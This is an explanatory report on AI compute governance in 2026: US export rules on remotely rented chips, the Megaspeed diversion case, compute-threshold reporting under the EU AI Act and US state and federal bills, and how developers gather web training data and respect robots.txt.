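Computing power in linked data centers counts together toward the limit. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that sites are linked if a network lets them work as a single pool, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a big cluster between two buildings. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centers, which would help it serve customers and run small experiments, but not carry out a single large training run.

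Chip sellers must now check their customers' customers. To show that it did not know about a restricted use, a seller must obtain records of how the data center screens its clients, including whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data center will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers customers from other countries that act as intermediaries by training or providing models for a Chinese company.

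A foreign data center also needs a license if, after delivery, it starts renting more than the limit to Chinese companies. Operators that were already doing so have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get one. BIS will decide each application case by case. Recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users, are exempt if the operator files a report. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) says the exemption excludes anything that uses generative models. ByteDance could presumably rent chips to choose which videos people see, but not to run a chatbot on the same machines.

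### Five more countries, and an exemption for American companies

The rule separately requires a license for any advanced chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will end up in China. Holland & Knight lists a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies. Commerce can add other countries. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), Commerce also says it may impose import restrictions on countries whose governments tolerate evasion, and Malaysia will require its data centers to disclose their chip imports and power use.

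Companies with headquarters in the United States do not need the five-country license, but they have to file monthly reports. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports must give the parties, the destination, the chip model, its TPP, the quantity and the date. So Microsoft can equip a data center in Malaysia without this license, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for BIS to grant one. Microsoft would still need a license to rent more than 12 million TPP there to Chinese companies.

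The biggest gap is inside the United States. Chips in an American data center have not left the country, so the rule doesn't apply to them, and a Chinese company may rent as many as an American cloud company will rent to it. If the worry is that a Chinese developer will train a powerful model, it makes little difference whether the chips are in Virginia or Johor, Malaysia. One argument for allowing these rentals is that American authorities can inspect the machines and order them switched off.

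The rule also has a legal weakness. BIS had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it explicit power over rented computing, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that the agency thought it needed a new law. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS acted under its existing authority. Challengers will still have trouble, since the 2018 export control act shields most BIS decisions from the usual court review of agency actions.

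BIS says that some of this renting was illegal all along. The 2023 rule covered chips "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters, and the agency now reads those words to include chips in any data center where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half the computing. It wants companies that understood the rule differently to report themselves. Their reading was somewhat understandable, given the opinions of 2009 and 2014, and it's not clear that many will come forward.

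### Megaspeed

The rule came out during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips. Commerce began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. A joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) gives an official account of the case, and Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets it out step by step. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, American agents and Singaporean officials visited the company and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

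Little more became public until November 2026, when news outlets reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had had an affair with Alice Huang. Some US officials suspect her of spying for China. China calls the accusation groundless, and CNN reported that US officials disagreed about the evidence. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, and Nvidia reinstated him eleven days later.

On the day of his return, Commerce added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Any American export to them now needs a license, which BIS will probably refuse. These were the first additions to the list since October 2025. *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* (Pereira, 2026) reports that the official ground was a "significant risk" of diversion. As of late November,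 prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed. The company says that it obeys US export law and that Alice Huang left in August 2025.

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the government blacklisted Megaspeed. This counts in Nvidia's favor, though Nvidia acted only after investigators had asked for its records. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly asked whether Nvidia had known its client and made a robust effort to prevent leaks. Nvidia has since set up an export control committee.

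It is also unclear how much of the Megaspeed case involved smuggling and how much involved renting. The company broke undisputed rules if it shipped chips to China, but if it kept them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese customers, whether it broke the law may depend on the new reading of the 2023 rule.

### How many chips get through illegally?

Nobody has a good count of smuggled chips. According to the joint statement, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations over the smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The median is less than a sixth of the number BIS approved for legal sale in six months.

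Smugglers use simple methods. In a Texas case that the Justice Department announced in December 2025, a group bought at least $160 million of H100s and H200s through front companies and replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Mast's committee says Nvidia applied for licenses to sell through possible smuggling fronts. Nvidia says its approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

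An inspector can count machines on the day of a visit, but the owner can move them the following week. Checking a chip's location by network timing would be harder to evade. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it signed with a secret key stored in its hardware. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets the reply within 2 milliseconds of sending the number, the chip is at most 200 kilometers away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, could not reply in less than 38 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, since network congestion can also delay replies from a chip that is where it should be.

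The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would require some form of location check on controlled chips before export. Nvidia objects to any mandatory tracking or remote off switch, which it says would give hackers a way in and make foreign buyers distrust American products. There was some evidence of that distrust in July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a back door and referred to American proposals for tracking. Nvidia has nonetheless written software that can estimate a chip's location, but installing it is optional, so smugglers can avoid it.

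Another bill, Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act, would let Congress review and block large chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales. Supporters hope to attach chip measures to the annual defense act, according to Pereira. They have until January 3, 2027, when any bill that Congress hasn't passed lapses.

None of these location checks would catch remote renting, because a chip rented to a customer in Beijing can stay in Malaysia, where its owner says it is. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* relays a New York Times report on such a site, known as A201, which is due to open in Malaysia in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars of Nvidia servers for a Chinese technology company. At a guess of $4 million a rack, $200 million would buy 50 racks of GB300s, compared with the three that the new limit allows without a license.

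### Do the controls slow Chinese developers?

Export controls have almost certainly reduced the computing capacity available to Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Licensing records also include requests for 3.4 million chips in six months, equal to about a sixth of all the H100 equivalents that chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Some of these requests may be inflated, but it is hard to believe that the companies already had enough chips.

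How much this has slowed their models is less clear. The best Chinese models have stayed within months of the American leaders, but their developers had H800s, then H20s, then chips rented abroad, so their progress is poor evidence of what a strict control would do. They can also save compute through distillation. The November rule is the first to restrict the route that the largest Chinese developers were using, and it applies to existing contracts only from February.

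Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for years that the export controls backfire. In May 2025 he called them a failure, said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent, and warned that the sales it lost were funding Huawei's development. If Chinese programmers write their software for Huawei's chips, Nvidia loses the hold its own software gives it over them, and the United States loses whatever influence came with that.

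The usual reply to Nvidia is that production, not demand, limits Huawei's sales. China has no EUV machines and too little high-bandwidth memory, and Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. On that estimate, BIS approved the sale of more than four times as many chips in half a year as Huawei could make in a full year. As long as Huawei can sell everything it makes, an H200 sold to Tencent adds to China's computing capacity and takes little business from Huawei. Beijing's restrictions weaken Nvidia's case further, because they suggest that China would push its companies toward domestic chips even if Washington lifted every control.

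Huang's argument gets stronger with time, because each year of guaranteed demand helps Huawei and its suppliers improve, and eventually they may make enough chips to export. BIS has tried to limit those exports too, warning in May 2025 guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" US export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). People who expect the decisive advances in AI within a few years tend to accept a stronger Huawei later in exchange for a weaker China now, while those who think the contest will last decades don't think that is worth it.

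The licensing policy is difficult to defend on either view. The 75,000 H200s in one approved order, running for 90 days at 35 percent utilization, could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP inside China. That is about 100 times as much computation as a Malaysian data center may rent to the buyer without a license.

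## Must a developer report a large training run or computing cluster?

An American developer that installs AI chips in the United States needs no export license and does not appear to have to report them to any government agency. No frontier AI law in force in the United States or the European Union in December 2026 seems to require a company to report the computing capacity it buys or rents, or to get approval for it. These laws apply only when a company trains, or plans to train, a very large model.

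Governments have tried to write reporting rules triggered by computing capacity and others triggered by training runs. A capacity rule would let officials see who could carry out a large training run, perhaps a year before it starts. A cloud company could also confirm the reported capacity, because it knows how many chips it has rented out. A training rule affects fewer companies and gives officials more information about the model, but they usually have to rely on the developer's own count of the FLOP used.

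Some laws with other purposes do reveal capacity figures. Data centers in the EU with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power must report their installed power and energy use every year. American companies that ship advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries must now report the shipments to BIS each month. The most detailed account of any developer's compute is in Anthropic's prospectus, which securities law required.

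### The 2023 order

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report both large training runs and large computing clusters. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. A company that trained or planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP had to tell the Commerce Department and hand over its safety test results. A company that acquired a large computing cluster had to report the cluster's location and computing power.

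A cluster counted as large if its machines were in one data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. About 100,000 H100s reach that speed in 16-bit operations, but the order did not specify a bit length, and about 50,500 would have been enough in 8-bit operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 35 percent utilization performs 10²⁶ FLOP in about 33 days, so the cluster and training-run thresholds are reasonably consistent.

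In September 2024, BIS proposed to collect this information every quarter and to require companies to report clusters they planned to acquire in the next six months. This is the closest the United States has come to requiring advance notice of a compute purchase. BIS never issued a final rule, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that by May 2025 the administration had replaced many of Biden's AI orders with its own, which were meant to speed up development.

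Commerce had also proposed, in January 2024, that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer that rented capacity to train a large model with possible uses in cyberattacks. The identity checks were based on an order from the end of Trump's first term, aimed at hackers who rent American servers, while the training reports were based on Biden's order. Commerce had not finished either part when Biden left office, and the revocation of his order removed the basis for the training reports. The export rule of November 2026 requires customer checks, but only at data centers outside the United States.

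California considered a similar rule for its own cloud companies. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have placed duties on compute providers and auditors as well as developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. The operator of a cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second would have had to identify any customer renting enough capacity to train a covered model, ask about the customer's plans, and be able to shut down the customer's machines. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

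Trump's order on frontier models, signed in June 2026, sets up voluntary testing before release. A clause quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) says that nothing in its section of the order authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Yet later that month, Anthropic said it had halted access to two models on June 12 because of export control restrictions, which lasted until June 30, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The government can therefore use laws written for other purposes to interrupt access to a frontier model, without any compute threshold.

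### Notice to the European Commission

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring notice before a large run. It covers companies anywhere in the world that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. If training a model takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes the model is capable enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning harm on the scale of the whole EU market. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

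The second of those dates can fall before training begins. The Act's preamble notes that developers know roughly how large a run will be because they have to allocate computing capacity in advance. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines ask developers to estimate a run's compute before pretraining starts and accept an error of up to 30 percent.

A developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model does not pose systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on its capabilities or number of users. It can change the threshold without a new law.

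Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers that hold it from theft. Developers of smaller general-purpose models must also document their training, including the compute they used, unless the model is free and open-source. Every developer of a general-purpose model, open-source or not, must disclose some information about the model's training data.

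The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or punish anyone until August 2, 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order changes. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance.

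The EU has since amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The postponement does not affect the Commission's powers over large models, though a shortage of staff is more likely to weaken them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

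The Act also contains little about models used only within the company that develops them. A developer that trains a model in Texas for its own researchers and never offers it in Europe probably does not have to notify the Commission.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar frontier AI laws. The laws apply to developers but not to cloud providers, which SB 1047 would have covered.

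| Law | Covered models | Heaviest duties fall on | Main duties | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designated | Every developer of a covered model | Notice, testing, risk reduction, incident reports | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, model reports, incident reports | January 2026 |
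| New York RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Close to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Close to California's | Close to California's | Close to California's, plus a yearly outside audit | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

California's SB 53 has two levels of requirements (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a report when it releases the model and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. If such a company and its affiliates had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year, it must also publish a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more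 than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which the EU's notice probably does not cover.

SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the state that it has crossed 10²⁶ FLOP, or to publish its count. The threshold only determines which developers have duties under the law. Since developers of closed models rarely disclose their training compute, outsiders usually have to estimate it to judge whether the law covers a particular model.

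Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original act defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million on compute in total. It also covered models made by distilling a frontier model. The amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and dropped the distillation clause.

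The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $1 million on compute about every 13 minutes. The fine will hardly deter a company of that size, though a public finding that it hid a safety problem might.

New York's regulator, the Department of Financial Services, has more power than California's. It has broad authority to write and enforce rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's law, signed on July 6, 2026, is the first to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028, according to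 Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Under a revenue test, a start-up with several billion dollars from investors and no product could train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and owe only the lighter duties. Spending tests cover such companies, but to apply them a regulator has to obtain private accounts.

### Bills in Congress

The leading federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It uses the 10²⁶ threshold too, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels above it:

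- Every developer over the threshold would publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents.
- A developer with more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years would also register with the department, publish a safety framework and have a yearly audit.
- Above $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending, a developer would also need a licensed outside organization to assess its safety work continuously.

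A start-up with no revenue would escape the second level, however much it spent. The summary lists no duty to report chips or clusters. But the bill would give the federal government its first explicit power to stop a training run. If the Commerce secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk, an emergency order could suspend a model's development as well as its release. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding.

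Anthropic's October 2026 draft would set a higher bar. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other agency could, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft would also override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, later said the company would revise the wording on state laws.

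The draft grew out of a proposal by Anthropic (2026), which suggested a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development. That is a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, and Anthropic would itself have to comply. The lower threshold would add little burden for Anthropic, because its own models would almost certainly exceed either one. It might cover smaller competitors that the higher threshold would not, but the proposal's revenue and spending tests would exempt most of them.

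Other bills go further. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed an Energy Department program that would test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up a federal safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

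Congress had passed none of these bills by early December, a month before they lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It has a better chance than the original because Democrats will control both chambers in January, but Trump would still have to sign it.

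### China and the United Kingdom

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, have no compute threshold. A company that offers a service to the public must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. Reviewers look mainly at the model's output and the sources of its training data. The rules exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, whatever their size. Beijing influences compute in other ways, such as by ordering which chips companies and state-funded data centers may buy.

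The United Kingdom has relied on voluntary agreements with developers, under which its AI Security Institute tests models before release. The Labour government promised in 2024 to put binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill to do so by the end of 2025.

### Is training compute a good thing to measure?

A compute threshold has practical advantages over the alternatives. A developer can calculate a training run's FLOP in advance at almost no cost, whereas nobody can measure a model's dangerous abilities until the model exists. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP also exempts nearly every AI company, because a run that large takes tens of thousands of advanced chips for weeks, and few companies can pay for that.

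Critics reply that FLOP measures the computation used to train a model, which is an unreliable guide to what the model can do. Newsom gave this reason for vetoing SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialized models could be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same FLOP threshold but requires much less of developers.

Better algorithms are the main reason the link between training compute and capability weakens. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a level that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years. By the usual formula, DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3 405B, yet it matched or beat Llama on most of the tests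 DeepSeek published. Of the two models, only Llama is over the EU's threshold.

The EU rules and the American laws both count later training stages toward their thresholds, so the complaint that thresholds ignore these stages is mostly out of date. New York's threshold includes later training and fine-tuning as well as the original run, according to Davis Polk, and the text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) explicitly includes reinforcement learning.

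Suppose a small company downloads an open model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and fine-tunes it for a week. Read literally, the American definitions could make that company a frontier developer, because they count the original training run toward the total. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines avoid this by treating a company that modifies a model as its developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

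Distillation is harder to handle with a compute threshold. Suppose a model with 400 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a smaller model with 40 billion. Writing the text takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training on it takes 2.4 × 10²⁴. The EU counts compute used to generate training data, so the smaller model's total is 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU threshold of 10²⁵. With half as much text, it would be well under. The model is far below the American threshold, which is ten times higher. Neither jurisdiction counts the much larger amount of compute used to train the first model, though most of what the smaller model has learned comes from that training. The clause New York deleted would have covered such a model directly.

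The thresholds also ignore the compute a developer uses to run a finished model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. If a developer spent 10²⁶ FLOP running a model with 400 billion active parameters, it would get about 125 trillion tokens, enough for a very large number of agents to work on one research problem, and none of that compute would count toward the thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the large companies that build frontier AI, as American law does with banks and insurers, so that the rules apply to everything such a company does with its models.

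Defenders of thresholds accept much of this. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute should serve as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, with testing used to judge whether they are dangerous. The filter can be crude if testing corrects its mistakes. If it picks out a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork and tests.

That defense is persuasive for harmless models above the threshold but much less so for dangerous models below it, which nobody is required to test. The EU's law handles both cases, since the Commission can designate a smaller model. SB 53 has no such provision, so the legislature would have to amend it. The FRONTIER Act would require a review every two years and let Commerce raise the threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms make dangerous models cheaper to train, as Anthropic's proposal says may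 happen, the bill would allow adjustment only in the wrong direction.

Spending tests like those in the FRONTIER Act cover part of what the FLOP count misses. A capacity threshold, like the one in the 2023 order, would also cover the computing power used to run models, since developers train and serve models on the same chips. But it would apply to many companies that train no frontier models, such as ordinary cloud businesses. Officials would need to ask what each cluster was for, roughly as SB 1047 would have required cloud companies to do.

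## Where does the training data come from?

Developers can rent compute from a handful of companies, but nobody sells 15 trillion tokens of text, so they assemble it from the open web, books, licensed archives, work they commission from people, and text written by other models. Text from the open web costs the least. Data used later in training is more expensive, and a single well-made task can cost more than a thousand dollars.

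### Crawling the web and cleaning it

A web crawler is a program that starts with a list of addresses, downloads each page, extracts the links and adds the new ones to its list. A well-designed crawler pauses between requests to the same site and sends a name, called a user agent, that identifies it to the site's owner. OpenAI collects training data with GPTBot, and Anthropic with ClaudeBot.

Many developers start with Common Crawl, a nonprofit that crawls the web about once a month and gives away the results. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that its crawler, CCBot, collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts in two weeks. About a third of the addresses were new to Common Crawl. The July 2025 crawl was larger, with 2.42 billion pages from 47.6 million hosts, according to *July 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2025). Websites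 blocking CCBot may explain some of the fall, but Common Crawl also decides how much to fetch each time.

The download is free, but very little of it is worth training on. *CuraWeb* (2026) documents a cleaning of twelve years of Common Crawl's English pages:

| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw documents | 184.9 billion |
| Remove exact copies | 41.4 billion |
| Remove known spam and adult sites | 39.1 billion |
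| Apply simple rules, such as a minimum length | 34.2 billion |
| Remove pages that a small model scores as badly written, incoherent, incomplete or unsafe | 23.2 billion |
| Remove near-copies | 6.4 billion |

Exact copies are easy to find because software can compute a short fingerprint of each page, and identical pages have identical fingerprints. Near-copies take two passes. The first looks for short word sequences that pages share. The second compares the pages' meaning, which catches pages such as a salary calculator that a site repeats for every state with different numbers. In some groups of this kind, 99.96 percent of the pages were redundant.

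Scoring 39.1 billion pages with a 300-million-parameter model would cost roughly $37,000, at $2 an hour to rent an H100. At about 1,000 tokens a page, the pages contain 39 trillion tokens, and at two FLOP per parameter per token, scoring them takes about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. One H100 at 35 percent utilization would need some 18,600 hours. Pretraining Llama 3 405B took about 1,600 times as much compute.

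Cleaning also deletes good text. A common rule drops pages with too few letters, which is meant to catch garbled text but also removes pages full of mathematical formulas. With the usual rules, the fourth step in the table would have left 12.7 billion documents instead of 34.2 billion. The amount of usable text also depends on how it is extracted from each page. *AICC* (2025) describes a model that separates a page's main text from its menus and advertisements. It yielded 372 billion tokens, 17 percent more than the 317 billion a standard tool extracted from the same crawls.

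The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its training data, used a similar process for its Olmo 3 model. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), it cut 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents to 9.7 billion, or about 8 trillion tokens. Both projects kept a little under 4 percent of what they started with. The institute also ran its own crawler for academic papers, which avoided paywalls and sites that refused it. The crawler found 238 million PDFs, of which 108 million remained after cleaning.

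Developers have also collected speech. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos. At 150 words a minute, a million hours is about 12 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of a modern text dataset. If OpenAI wanted the transcripts as text, it was for their ordinary conversation, which is scarce on web pages.

### Robots.txt

Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away in robots.txt, a text file that crawlers are supposed to read first. The owner names a crawler and lists the parts of the site it should not visit. The format dates from 1994 and became an official internet standard, RFC 9309, in 2022. *terms.txt* (2026) points out that nothing on the server enforces these requests.

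Ignoring a website's robots.txt file is not clearly illegal in the United States, according to *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), but European copyright law gives some machine-readable refusals legal force. The file also has practical weaknesses, because an owner can refuse a particular crawler only after learning that it exists, and a developer that respects the file may still collect the same article from a site that copied it.

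How many sites refuse depends heavily on which sites one counts:

| Sites checked | Date | Share refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 leading US and British news sites | January 2026 | 79 percent refuse at least one training crawler |
| World's 10,000 most popular sites | November 2026 | 17.8 percent refuse CCBot; 16.8 percent refuse GPTBot |
| Czech sites | October 2026 | 3.8 percent refuse AI training in some form |
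| German sites | October 2026 | 0.7 percent refuse AI training in some form |

The news figure comes from a count by the marketing firm BuzzStream, reported in Search Engine Journal's *Most Major News Publishers Block AI Training & Retrieval Bots*. The figures for the most popular sites come from AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026), which first reported that 25.2 percent refused GPTBot. That figure included 715 sites whose servers would not provide their robots.txt file. Under RFC 9309, a crawler may treat that response as if the site had no restrictions, so AnswerIndex removed those sites and based its percentages on the 6,368 whose file it could read. A crawler that follows the standard may therefore treat a site whose firewall blocks every bot as if its owner had no objection to crawling.

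Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million sites in five Central European countries to find out who had written their refusals of AI training. Defaults set by the companies that supply website software account for 78 percent of Czech refusals and 15 to 20 percent in Poland, Hungary and Germany. When a company refuses AI training by default, 60 to 95 percent of its sites carry the refusal, compared with at most 2.1 percent when the site owner has to switch it on. The survey undercounts refusals because it took its lists of sites from Common Crawl, which leaves out sites that block its crawler. In a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, about a third of the refusals came from sites missing from the list.

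The sites that refuse are often large and well edited, so refusals remove a larger share of text than of sites. According to *terms.txt*, by April 2024 refusals covered only about 5 percent of the tokens in several widely used web datasets, but more than a quarter of the tokens from the best-maintained sites. In May 2025, during the search antitrust case, Bloomberg reported that an internal Google document showed the company had dropped 80 billion of 160 billion tokens because publishers had opted out. A Google DeepMind vice president confirmed in court that Google's search division could still train on those pages.

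### Do AI crawlers obey?

The big developers' training crawlers mostly obey robots.txt, the file a website uses to tell crawlers what they may not crawl, or did when researchers last watched them closely. For *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), researchers logged the crawlers that visited their own test websites. Seven obeyed the file, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot and Meta's. Bytespider, ByteDance's crawler, read the file and crawled the site anyway. Of 23 crawlers run by third parties, 20 never requested the file.

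More recent figures look much worse. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* reports that 13 percent of AI bot requests went against robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. By the fourth quarter the share was 30 percent, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*, and 42 percent for ChatGPT-User, the bot that fetches a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question. TollBit sells a paywall for bots, so it benefits when these numbers are high.

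Most of that increase probably has little to do with training. In TollBit's data, training crawls fell about 15 percent between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while fetches for chatbot answers rose by about a third. Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents* (2026) reports about 790 visits a day to its own server from GPTBot and 11,100 from ChatGPT-User. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person asked for the page. Perplexity, an AI search company, takes the same view of its own fetching bot, while Anthropic says all three of its bots obey the file. TollBit counts every request to a forbidden address as a violation, whatever the reason.

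In the first half of 2026, the crawler Bytespider reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in their robots.txt files, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*.

All of these measurements miss crawlers that hide their identity. To catch some of them, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, built 20 websites that showed each visitor a different set of invented facts. One crawler might read that Alice came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. The researchers then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. A chatbot that answered "Los Angeles" had got its information from the second crawler. Many of the chatbots relied on visitors that posed as ordinary web browsers, and some kept repeating the facts after the researchers had blocked crawlers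 or taken the sites down. The experiment covered live answers, not training, but a crawler can disguise itself for either purpose. Digiday's *Media Briefing* describes a gray market of undeclared scraping that is much larger than the declared traffic. True compliance is therefore almost certainly lower than the logs show.

### Blocking and charging

Publishers used to accept crawling because search engines sent readers back to them, but that is happening less. The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked an ordinary search result on 8 percent of visits when Google showed an AI summary and on 15 percent when it did not. Pew did not claim that the summaries caused the whole difference.

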